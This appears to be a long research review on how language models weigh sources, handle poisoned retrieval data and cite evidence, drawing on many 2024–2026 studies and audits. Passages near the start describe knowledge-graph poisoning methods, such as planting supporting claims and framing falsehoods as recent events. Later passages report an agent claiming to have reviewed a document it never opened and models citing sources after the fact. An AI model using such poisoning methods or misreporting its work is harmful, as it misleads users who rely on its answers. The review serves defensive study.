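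The models in this study are old, but the newer GPT-5.1 also lost much of its accuracy in the experiment that paired false triples with true text. The risk from a public graph is harder to judge. The attack altered private copies of Freebase extracts, so it shows what false triples do once a system uses them, but not how long they would survive on a site where other editors can remove them, or how often vandalised entries reach the answers of AI products.

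### Graphs built from documents

Many organisations have no curated knowledge graph and build one automatically. In GraphRAG, a language model reads a collection of documents, extracts the people, things and relations they mention, and writes descriptions of them for later retrieval. An attacker who can add documents to the collection can influence the graph only through this extraction step, which provides some protection.

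Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an older attack in *GraphRAG under Fire* that plants short passages stating a wrong answer. It succeeded on 69.5% to 97.4% of questions against ordinary text retrieval, depending on the subject, and on 56.8% to 68.4% against two systems that build graphs. The difference was largest for cyber-security questions, where success fell from 97.4% to 68.4% on one system and 63.2% on the other, and smallest for geography and medicine, at about 10 to 13 points.

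The researchers give several reasons. The model that builds the graph may leave out the planted claim, and when it reads true and false passages together, it tends to write an accurate description. Retrieval also favours entities with many connections. In one example, a planted passage names the wrong defence against the computer worm Stuxnet. The correct answer relies on a well-known technique that many other entries mention, while the false one relies on an entry with hardly any links.

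Later attacks overcame much of this protection. Liang and colleagues designed one that falsifies a relation several questions depend on, then adds supporting claims so that the relation is not isolated. It succeeded on up to 98% of questions and needed less planted text than the older method. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *KEPo* that the success of older attacks fell by as much as 80% on graphs built from documents, but their own method outperformed those attacks. It presents the false claim as the latest development in a series of events that begins with true facts, so a system that prefers newer information is more likely to accept it.

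Neither the extraction step nor the preference for well-connected entries checks whether a claim is true. Both favour claims that the rest of the collection supports, which helps when the collection is mostly right. If a hundred documents repeated the incorrect census figure for Monowi and one local report gave the correct number, both would probably favour the census figure.

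## How do language models judge the credibility of a source?

A system might weigh conflicting claims better if it had information about who published each one, not just how many documents repeat it. Researchers have tested this by adding the source's name to a model's input and checking whether the answer changes. The effect varies a lot. Models often respond to a source's name, but they tend to favor official or well-known sources, and they can flag a source's evidence as suspicious and still rely on it.

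### Invented sources on conflicting tables

The experiment by Schuster and colleagues comes close to what an agent sees when two databases conflict. They took fictional people, buildings, companies and events from an existing collection and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or the location of a headquarters, to an equally plausible value. This gave 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. Because the entries are fictional, a model can't resolve the conflicts from memory.

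The team then attributed each table to an invented source: a government agency (such as the civil registry of a fictional town), a newspaper, a named private person, or a social media user (such as @GrantedMortal7505). Thirteen downloadable models with 3 to 72 billion parameters answered a question about the disputed detail by choosing A or B. The team showed every pair in both orders because models tend to favour one position.

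Let P(A | C) be the probability that a model gives to answer A when the tables have no sources, scaled so that A and B add up to 1. Let P(A | C′) be the same probability once the sources are there. The source preference is

SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C)

Suppose that without sources a model gives the letter A a probability of 0.44 and the letter B 0.36, with the rest spread over other words. Scaled so that A and B sum to 1, A's probability is 0.44 / 0.80 = 0.55. If table A comes from a civil registry and table B from a social media user, A's scaled probability might rise to 0.80. SP is then 0.25, or 25 percentage points in favour of the registry. "Preference" means only this shift, so a rise from 0.20 to 0.45 gives the same score, although the model would still be more likely to answer B.

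All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one marked as having none. Overall, they favoured government sources most, then newspapers, then private people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government and newspapers above both groups of individuals. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Personal traits mattered much less, though most models slightly favoured people with academic titles, women and older people.

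This order is a sensible default for many records, but it would give the wrong answer for Monowi, where a government agency puts the population at 2 and the only resident says it is 1. Schuster and colleagues mention a similar exception from a 1951 study, in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines. No fixed ranking of source types can be right everywhere, because how much trust a source deserves depends on the subject.

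The experiment also measures only how models respond to a source label. The researchers invented both the sources and the tables, so nobody could have checked whether a named source had issued its table. A model that shifts towards the civil registry is responding to the words "civil registry" without verifying anything. Anyone who can write to a database's source column could produce the same shift by typing those words.

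### Repetition can outweigh the source

Schuster and colleagues then pitted one government table against a social media claim that had more apparent support. They arranged that support in three ways:

| Support for the social media claim | Average change in preference (points) | Source that models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 | Social media |
| One table with both users named in its heading | 6.2 | Government |
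| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 | Social media |

Two users who agree are better evidence than one, at least if they didn't copy each other, but a user who posts the same table twice adds no evidence. The models treated these cases in nearly the opposite way, barely reacting to a second user's name in the heading but reversing their preference for the government when given a second copy of the table. They also usually preferred a repeated table with no source to a single table with one. Psychologists have found something similar in people, which they call the illusory truth effect. People rate a statement as more accurate if they have heard it before.

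Duplicates are common in real data. A badly written query can return the same row several times, and a retriever can fetch three copies of one web page. Removing exact copies before the model reads them would have solved the problem in this experiment. Removing duplicates is harder in practice, because copied claims are often reworded and a program can mistake two independent reports for duplicates. Schuster and colleagues showed with one small model that training can also reduce the effect.

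### Abstaining, and saying which source is better

When the two tables have no sources, a model has no basis for choosing between them. To test whether models would abstain, the researchers added a third option, "Can't be answered". Seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 4%. Qwen2.5 32B gave it the highest, 59.4%.

Adding sources had no consistent effect on how often models abstained. It lowered Qwen2.5 32B's abstention rate to 45.8% but raised the smaller Qwen2.5 14B's from 46.2% to 55.9%. Either change is defensible, since a government label gives a model some reason to choose, but the model can't verify the label. Most models almost always chose, with or without sources, which is harder to defend.

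The team also asked the models which of two sources was more credible, without showing them any tables. Across 15 contrasts and 13 models, this gave 195 comparisons of stated preference with behaviour. In 139, the stated preference matched the behaviour in direction but was significantly stronger. In 38, the two went in significantly opposite directions. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favoured tables from younger people but rated older people as more credible.

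Many of these reversals concern traits with weak effects, so they matter less than a reader might assume from the number 38. But models agreed with each other more when asked about sources (0.77, where 1 is complete agreement) than when using them (0.59). A developer who tests an agent by asking which sources it trusts will therefore see more consistent preferences than the agent shows when it answers questions.

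### What do models know about real publishers?

*Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) used 7,523 news sites to test whether models have any information about real sources, which tests with invented names can't show. The study's current version covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, the newest from September 2024. Each model received only a site's web address and rated the site's credibility from 0 to 1, or gave −1 if it had no information about the site. The study compared these ratings with a list that combines six sets of human ratings.

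On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the models' ratings agreed closely with each other, with an average Spearman's ρ of 0.79, but only moderately with the experts' ratings, at 0.50. Spearman's ρ compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The models therefore share many of their errors, presumably because they learned from many of the same web pages. This means a developer who takes the majority view of three models on a site can't treat their ratings as independent.

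Some errors came from confusing one site with another, as when five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for aldf.org, the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Larger models more often declined to rate obscure sites, while smaller ones made more mistakes, including rating sites they had failed to identify. By default, all the models rated left-leaning American sites somewhat more favourably than the experts did, and telling a model that it was a Democrat or a Republican moved its ratings towards that side.

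The experts' ratings can also be wrong. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models that read images treat eight news brands, describes Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings as contested and centred on the English-speaking world, and treats a model's agreement with them as agreement with one professional standard. A ρ of 0.50 could therefore understate how well the models judge credibility, though errors like the aldf.com one are wrong by any standard.

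Models also know a good deal about how prominent a site is. In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) asked five open models to rank web domains by PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on the links pointing to it. Using only the domain names, the best method gave a ρ of 0.75 for Qwen3-32B and about 0.66 for two Llama models with 8 billion parameters. Adding text from the pages usually made the rankings worse. When Qwen3-32B scored a whole list at once, for example, the text lowered ρ from 0.74 to 0.63.

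These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.50 for credibility, because each list contained one site from every level of importance, which made it easier to rank than a random sample. They show that even small models have learned a lot about which sites are prominent. But link counts only measure how many other sites point to a publisher, and a popular site can be unreliable.

#### The same source under another name

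A database may identify a source by a handle, an abbreviation or an internal code, which can change how a model treats the source. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models identical articles attributed to different outlets and asked which was better. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when it was labeled by name, but only 53% of the time when it was labeled by its handle, @apfactcheck. A model could presumably infer nothing about a source from a code such as "SRC-0147". Models' reliance on familiar wording also gives an impostor a reason to choose a name that resembles a trusted one.

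Khan and colleagues also found that models sensibly took the subject into account, which a fixed ranking of sources would not do. When choosing between research papers, models picked those attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the subject was medicine, but 19% of the time if it was computer vision. The models were less coherent in how they handled credentials, often treating an outlet's age differently depending on whether the label gave its age in years or its founding date.

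### Do real names change what models choose or believe?

Early research suggested that models mostly ignored signs of credibility. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave five models pairs of real web passages that supported opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They measured how often the models gave the answer each passage supported. The models gave a passage's answer considerably more often after the researchers added an opening line stating that the passage was about the question. Adding scientific references made no difference or made the models give that answer less often.

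However, Wan and colleagues didn't show the models the passages' web addresses, so their results concern how a text looks, not who published it. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are also long out of date. Later experiments gave the names of real sources, and recent models respond to those names, at least when choosing between items.

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested 12 models as search agents on 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers. The models included GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which are recent but not among the strongest of late 2026. Another model, which couldn't see the sources, judged which of the user's requirements each search result met. The team then compared results from different sites that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list.

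Every model favoured some sites and avoided others in all three areas, and the models largely agreed on which. The researchers estimated that GPT-5.6-Luna would select Walmart's items 24 percentage points more often than an average shopping site's. Ten of the 12 models preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia, which also sells hotel rooms.

These preferences could override the user's request. Song and colleagues looked at pairs of items where one met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected only one. When both items came from neutral sites, the agent selected the worse one 19% of the time. This rose to 68% when the worse item came from a site the model preferred and the better one from a site it avoided, and fell to 2% when the sites were reversed.

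The gap between 68% and 2% probably overstates the effect of the names. The researchers used the same runs to work out which sites a model preferred, so an item that was attractive for some other reason could contribute to both the preferences and the gap. A cleaner test kept each item's title and content and changed only the site it appeared to come from. All 12 models selected items more often under a preferred site's label, in all three areas.

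These preferences may be partly reasonable, because a search result seldom says how a shop handles refunds, and the shop's reputation is evidence about that. Song and colleagues found that supplying missing information weakened the preferences, which suggests that models use the source's name to infer what they aren't told. They also found that training can produce a less reasonable preference, since models trained to pick better items learned to favour a site when the better items usually came from it.

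#### One claim from one source

A source's name seems to matter much less when a model judges how credible a single claim is. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models, up to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told the model that a named news site had given a figure, and asked the question again. The figure was either correct or a third, half, twice or three times the correct value. The 132 sites were real and varied in popularity and in how reliable experts considered them.

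A model that took reliability into account would move its answer further when the figure came from a more reliable site. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this by comparing cases with the same question and figure but different sites. By chance alone, a model would move further for the more reliable site 50% of the time. All 13 models did so 51% or 52% of the time.

Popularity had about twice as much influence as reliability, but both effects were tiny (ρ = 0.07 and 0.03). These correlations are imperfect because the size of a revision also depends on the quantity in question. An answer about a country's population can change by millions, while a percentage can change by at most 100 points. The comparison of matched cases avoids this problem and still showed almost no effect.

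Newer and larger models were better at rejecting false figures but no better at distinguishing sources. GPT-5 kept a correct first answer 92% of the time after seeing a wrong figure, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But GPT-5 scored 51% on reliability, the same as GPT-3.5. Two models gave similar results when the prompt presented the claim as a snippet from a web search, so the models weren't merely doubting that the site had made the claim.

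This finding is compatible with the strong preferences that Schuster and colleagues measured. Their models had no answer of their own and saw two sources side by side, as different as a government agency and an anonymous account. Ashkinaze and colleagues showed one news site at a time to models that had already answered. An agent that queries a single database is in much the same position as these models, so adding a publisher's name to one row may do little unless the agent has another source to compare it with.

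A source label can also affect a model's stated confidence more than its accuracy. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o evidence that contained the right answers to science questions. Both models stated higher confidence when the evidence came from an authoritative source than when it came from an anonymous post or an individual, but their accuracy didn't always improve.

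### Does source information help with fact-checking?

If a model struggles to judge sources, a developer could look up each source's reputation and give it to the model. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, using 611 real claims for which a Google search had returned both supporting and opposing pages. One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French team over remarks by President Macron. Iran's Mehr News Agency repeated the claim, while the BBC reported that Pogba had called it fake.

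Three open models answered yes or no to whether each claim was true. The researchers added ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check at different stages. They either removed pages from sites with poor ratings, moved passages from better sites up the ranking, or put a description of the site next to each passage that the model read. These are the percentages of correct answers when the models answered directly:

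| Model | No source information | Poorly rated sites removed | Ratings used in ranking | Description beside each passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 71.4 | 71.5 | 67.8 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 75.6 | 79.2 |
| Mistral | 77.6 | 77.7 | 75.1 | 79.9 |

Showing source descriptions beside the passages helped all three models, but only by 5 to 14 claims out of 611. Using credibility ratings to rank the passages made all three worse. Ge and colleagues explain that a credible site may have little to say about the claim, so its passages can push out more useful ones. Removing pages can also discard evidence of what the false story was, which a model may need in order to recognise it. Turning a description into a single score also loses information.

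Most of the results in the table are less accurate than a program that always answered "no", which would be right 79.5% of the time because 486 of the 611 claims were false. For this reason the researchers also report a version of F1 that gives equal weight to true and false claims. Always answering "no" would score about 44 on this measure. With descriptions, Llama 3.1 rose from 66.1 to 68.0 and Mistral from 70.8 to 73.1. The paper's text mentions a 10-point gain for Llama 3.1, but the published scores show no gain of that size between matching prompts.

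F1 matters because a model can get fairly high accuracy by answering "no" to nearly everything. The models did this under majority voting, where each model judged every passage separately and the most common answer was used. Accuracy was between 79.5% and 79.9%, but F1 was just under 46.

People found the task hard too. In a small comparison, four language technology researchers each judged 10 claims. They were right about half the time, with or without information about the sources, and often answered "unsure". The people who labelled the data rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral, including many that Media Bias/Fact Check considers unreliable.

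### Why doesn't a model always use what it knows?

A model that treats reliable and unreliable sites alike may not know which is which, or it may know and fail to act on it. Ashkinaze and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by having models rate each site's reliability before revising their answers. The models' ratings correlated with the experts' (ρ = 0.41), so the models had some knowledge of which sites were reliable, though less than they would need. The size of their revisions also correlated with their own ratings (ρ = 0.46), but the ratings only partly determined how far the models moved towards a site's figure.

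The correlation of 0.46 is a rough estimate. Differences in scale between questions would tend to lower it. But the models rated the site after seeing the claim, so they may have rated it lower because the figure seemed absurd, which would raise the correlation.

#### Statistics that can't be right

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) provides more direct evidence, although it concerns the quality of a source's evidence rather than its name. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, read a workplace conversation in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as the percentage of customers a company keeps. In the key condition, one source disagreed with the other three and supported its figure by describing its method and giving some statistics, which were impossible in some versions.

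One impossible statistic was a 95% confidence interval, the range within which the true value plausibly lies, of 48.97% to 49.03% from a sample of 2,400 customers. A sample of that size gives an interval about 4 points wide, not 0.06. The researchers measured the dissenting source's influence as

(ŷ − c) / (a − c)

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the dissenting figure and c is the average of the other sources. If the others say 82%, the dissenter says 49% and the model estimates 53.5%, the influence is −28.5 / −33, or about 0.86. A score of 0 would mean that the model had followed the majority, and 1 that it had adopted the dissenter's figure.

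The same models also reviewed the dissenter's claim on its own. The table shows how often they identified the impossible interval in that review and how much influence the source had in the conversation:

| Model | Identified the impossible interval | Influence with valid statistics | Influence with impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0.72 | 0.64 |
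| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 97% | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 32B | 95% | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Every model could recognize that the interval was impossible, but impossible statistics reduced the source's influence little or not at all. Some models noticed the problem during the conversation and relied on the source anyway. Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the interval was suspicious, but still decided to "give significant weight" to the analysis. Opus 4.5 questioned the interval in only 15.4% of its runs about customer retention, and in 65% of those it still endorsed the source.

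The review prompt asked the model to look for statistical problems, while the conversation prompt asked for an estimate, so the two differed in more than the number of sources. All six models also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so Pradhan and Goley counted only answers that identified the specific flaw. The models also lacked the relevant knowledge in some scenarios. They rarely recognised an impossible statistic about advertising even on its own, and the best model, GPT-5.4, did so only 23% of the time.

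The difference in instructions doesn't explain everything, though. When the researchers asked for statistical checks within the conversation, some models gave less weight to both impossible and valid statistics. A description of a plausible method moved the models most of the way from the majority's estimate to the dissenter's. The models that Wan and colleagues tested two years earlier gave no such weight to scientific references. The tasks were different, but the contrast suggests that newer models may be more sensitive to the appearance of rigour.

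#### A rating has to be worked out and then applied

Pradhan and Goley also used probes on two of the models. Probes are simple classifiers that test whether a model's internal activity contains a given piece of information. When the model read a claim alone, a probe trained on one subject could separate valid from impossible statistics in another, with an average score of 0.87 for Qwen and 0.88 for OLMo, where 0.5 is chance. In the four-source conversation, these scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56, while a probe for whether the source described a legitimate method still scored 0.83 and 0.92. A failed probe can't prove that the information was absent, but the results fit the models' behaviour and suggest that the models represented how rigorous the source sounded but not that its numbers were impossible.

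Knowledge about a source can go unused in the same way. A language model judges a source only if its input leads it to, and a direct question such as "How reliable is this site?" does so much more dependably than a request for the population of a village. If the model writes down its judgment, that text becomes part of its input, along with the retrieved figure and any repetition of that figure. All of this text, and the order in which it appears, can influence the final answer, so the answer may not reflect the judgment.

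Ordinary software could apply the judgment instead, much as code outperformed models at choosing an action from the models' own factual answers in the study that Zhang cites. For numerical claims, Ashkinaze and colleagues describe a revision with the formula

new answer = old answer + α × (claim − old answer)

where α is the weight given to the claim. If a model first answers 100 and a source says 200, a program that set α to the model's own rating of the source would give 120 for a source rated 0.2 and 190 for one rated 0.9. The program would never forget to use the rating, but it would also apply the wrong ones faithfully, and ratings that agree with experts only at a ρ of 0.4 to 0.5 would often be wrong.

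## Does a citation show that the source was checked?

AI assistants often put a link or a numbered reference beside a claim. This citation shows only that the system attached that source to the claim. It does not show that the source exists, that it supports the claim, that the model used it, or that it is reliable, though readers may take it as a sign that the assistant consulted the source and found it sound.

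Suppose a model answers from its training that Elsie Eiler is the only resident of Monowi, then cites a spam blog because it appears in the search results and mentions her name. The blog does state that Eiler is the only resident, but the model didn't get its answer there, and the blog publishes false claims as readily as true ones. A reader who opens the link will find the claim confirmed and see neither problem.

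A citation can also have all four properties when the answer is false. For example, an agent might take the incorrect count of two residents for Monowi from the census table and cite the Census Bureau.

### Answering first and citing afterwards

Researchers who evaluate citations mostly ask whether the cited document supports the claim. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call this correctness and argue that it isn't enough. If A is the set of documents the model retrieved, they call a citation of document a for claim c faithful when

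- a is in A,
- a supports c, and
- a had a causal influence on c.

In their example, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that states this. The output is the same whether the model took the answer from the page or already had it and then looked for a page that agreed. The citation is faithful in the first case. In the second it is correct but unfaithful, which they call post-rationalisation.

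Some systems write the answer first and then search for pages to cite, so their citations are unfaithful by design. Others have the model read the documents before it writes an answer with citations, which gives the citations a better chance of being faithful. Wallat and colleagues tested a system of this kind. It used Command R+, which Cohere trained to cite its sources, and gave the model five Wikipedia passages per question.

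The researchers took a phrase, usually about four tokens long, for which the model had cited a source. They added it to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. For example, when asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model had answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The researchers added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer and now cited the Nixon passage too.

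| Passage that received the phrase | Answers that repeated the phrase | Answers that cited the altered passage |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant to the question but not cited before | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited before for another statement | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The paper's abstract overstates the result by saying that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The 57% is how often the model cited passages that the researchers had doctored, so it is weak evidence about the model's ordinary citations. It also doesn't show that the answers came from memory, since the model may have taken "Carl Weathers" from the two genuine passages and added the Nixon passage because the name matched. The experiment does show that a matching phrase can be enough for the model to cite a passage.

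Even this is less certain for the relevant passages, because a text about *Rocky* that ends with an actor's name hints at the answer. To check this, the researchers gave the model only the altered passage. It produced the phrase in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 41% when it had one or all of the passages it originally cited. So most altered passages were not enough to produce the answer, but the original passages often weren't either.

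A more direct test would change the fact in the cited document and see whether the answer changes. The experiments on corrupted returns did this, although they measured answers, not citations. When an agent replaced a correct answer with a tool's false one, the tool had clearly influenced it, so a citation of that tool would have been faithful. A faithful citation therefore doesn't show that the model checked the source.

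Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model could cite "model memory" when it answers from what it learned in training. That would be more honest than citing an irrelevant link, but it works only if the model can tell where its answer came from.

### A label can change the citation but not the answer

Citations can also change for reasons unrelated to a document's content. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) labelled documents as written by a human or by a language model. They tested three models on 500 questions from each of two collections, and only one of the documents retrieved for each question contained the answer.

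In the cleanest comparison, all the documents were the human-written originals and only the labels changed. Either the document with the answer carried the "model" label and the others the "human" label, or the reverse. These are the percentages for one of the two collections, with the "model" label on the answer document first and the "human" label second:

| Model | Cited documents that contained the answer | Questions where the model cited the right document | Correct answers |
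|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.8 → 69.1 | 70.6 → 74.0 | 79.4 → 78.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.7 → 57.4 | 69.6 → 77.6 | 78.4 → 80.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 44.8 → 52.3 | 71.8 → 77.2 | 77.2 → 78.0 |

All three models favoured documents labelled as human-written, even when Llama 3 had rewritten every document. The label was unrelated to which document held the answer here, though a preference for human authors might be defensible in general.

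The answers barely changed. With the labels reversed, Llama 3 cited the wrong document more often but answered correctly almost as often, so choosing a citation seems to be partly separate from producing an answer. The models tested are long out of date, and newer ones may respond less to such labels.

### How good are the sources that assistants cite?

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, assessed 3,996 web sources from 12 systems, which answered or ran searches for the same 100 questions. The questions covered shopping, fact-checking, debates, multi-step research and everyday queries from the forum Quora. Each page received a score from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. Three concern its content: relevance, factual accuracy and neutrality. The other five are freshness, a clear owner, an accountable author, the site's authority and a readable layout. If C is the sum of the three content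 scores and M the sum of the other five, the overall score is

100 × (1.5C + M) / 47.5

A page with the worst mark on everything would still score 20. The table gives the average overall scores, with three of the criteria:

| System | Overall | Relevance | Factual accuracy | Site authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.1 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83.4 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Gensee | 81.8 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
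| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.3 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Exa | 80.1 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Google Search | 79.9 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.4 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.0 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 78.5 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Tavily | 78.3 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.2 |

GPT-5's lead is clear, but the other 11 systems are within about five points of each other, so their order is less certain. A language model gave the scores. On 45 pages that two graduate students also scored, its scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.37 to 0.91 points, depending on the criterion. The team had used those 45 pages to tune the scoring, so agreement on new pages could be worse. One of the paper's authors is affiliated with GenseeAI, which makes the third-ranked tool.

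Jin and colleagues scored only the cited pages, so the results don't show whether a page supports the sentence that cites it. A system could also cite good sources and still answer poorly. GPT-4o ranked fourth for its sources, but its answers to the multi-step research questions exactly matched the reference answers only 5% of the time, the lowest rate of the nine systems that produced answers.

Assistants also rarely tell readers who is behind a source. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a September 2026 audit by NewsGuard, which sells ratings of news sites and so has a stake in the problem. NewsGuard examined 168 answers that seven chatbots gave to election questions. In 48.2% of them, the chatbot cited at least one partisan site that resembled a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard built its prompts around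 12 of these sites, so the rate for ordinary election questions is probably lower.

A chatbot can be good at rejecting false claims and still not mention who publishes a source. A month earlier, NPR and NewsGuard had tested how chatbots handled false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

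### Do the cited pages support the answers?

The most recent large audit on this question covers Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results. The New York Times commissioned it from Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports results for 1,609 factual questions from early 2026. The Overviews gave the correct answer 91% of the time, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their cited sources. Of the 4,876 claims, 67% were supported.

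These figures may be too harsh. Oumi compared the claims only with the text fragments that Google's links pointed to, so a claim with support elsewhere on the same page would count as unsupported. Oumi used its own unreleased model to judge support, and the one human check that Webb describes in detail covered only 25 accurate Overviews. Google objected that the questions, which come from an OpenAI benchmark, don't resemble real searches and that some have wrong reference answers.

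Support also seemed to get worse as accuracy improved. On the 158 questions that Oumi could compare across two versions of the system, correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while the share of all Overviews that were correct but not fully supported rose from 37% to 56%. Among correct answers alone, the share not fully supported rose from about 42% to 60%. The New York Times article, which appeared in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, wrongly gives 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers.

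Two cases from the article show different ways a citation can fail. Google said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, although the museum opened in May 1986. One of the three sources it cited gave no date, another was inexact, and the third, a Wikipedia page, gave both years. When asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's own list of 165 inductees, which included Ma, but said there was no record of his induction.

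*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an older audit by the EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters, used human judges. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The German broadcaster DW, which took part, reports that 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major factual errors. Both audits found bad sourcing to be more common than wrong answers. The EBU was still using the audit's figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), but the assistants have changed a good deal since the audit.

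### Do readers notice?

Unsupported citations would do less harm if more readers followed them. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to Reeves (2026) in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how citations affect trust. Each of 303 people asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own, read its short answers and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no citations, one or five. Those who saw citations got either relevant links or links from other people's questions. Even the relevant links came from a web search run after ChatGPT had answered, so none of them was faithful in Wallat and colleagues' sense.

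Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. In the supplement to *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, relevant citations raised trust by an estimated 0.39 points compared with none. The effect of random citations was 0.27 points smaller, which leaves an increase of about 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but they don't report a separate test of this small increase. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of more than 2 points, so the increase could easily be due to chance. Their analysis also treats one person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all the effects look more certain than they are.

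Readers checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). "Checking" meant hovering over a citation to see its web address, not opening the page. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less, but they chose whether to check, so they may have done so because they already doubted the answer. People who checked a random citation didn't significantly lower their trust in later answers, though this comparison rests on few cases.

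### When the source is a query result

A link to a web page leads to text that a reader can compare with the answer, but a link to a database often leads to a search form. Two agents could link to the same census database and give different populations for Monowi, two residents if the agent asked for 2020 and one if it asked for 2010. To check either answer, a reader needs the query, the version of the data and the rows that came back. An ordinary link contains none of these, though some systems can keep records that tie an answer to exact rows.

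Support is also harder to define. If an agent reports how many Nebraska villages have fewer than ten residents, the number may not appear in any row. Its support is the matching rows, the condition that selected them and the counting. Changing "fewer than ten" to "ten or fewer" could change the answer without changing the link. In Zhang's example of the 343 accounts, the link would be the same for the right count and the wrong one.

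Claims that something is missing are even harder to check. A reader can refute the answer about Yo-Yo Ma by finding his name in a list of 165. In a table with millions of rows, the reader would need to know what the agent searched for, because a search for a misspelt name returns the same empty result as a search for someone who isn't in the table.

The data may also have changed since the agent answered, as in Zhang's fraud case. An investigator who follows a link to the current data will then see that it doesn't match the agent's answer, but can't tell whether the agent misread the rows or someone later corrected them.

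If the software logs every tool call, it is easier to check whether an agent consulted a source when the answer is supposed to come from a query than when it comes from the model's memory. Such a log would have revealed that Gemini 3 Flash never opened a financial-aid application it claimed to have reviewed. The log would record which data reached the model, but not whether the answer depended on that data.

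Finally, some rows in a table can be more reliable than others. A reader can judge a newspaper article partly by the newspaper, but when a table combines data from good and bad suppliers, a link to it makes all the rows look equally trustworthy.

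## Can prompts, labels or training make models more careful?

Prompts, labels and training can make models more careful, but most of the gains so far are small. Any remedy should be judged both by how much it reduces the adoption of false data and by how much accuracy is lost when the data is correct. Both measures are needed because a model that ignored every tool would never adopt false data from them, but would be much less accurate when the data is correct.

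Suppose a remedy lowers adoption by g percentage points when results are false and lowers accuracy by c points when they are correct. If a share q of all results is false, and both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the remedy is worth using when

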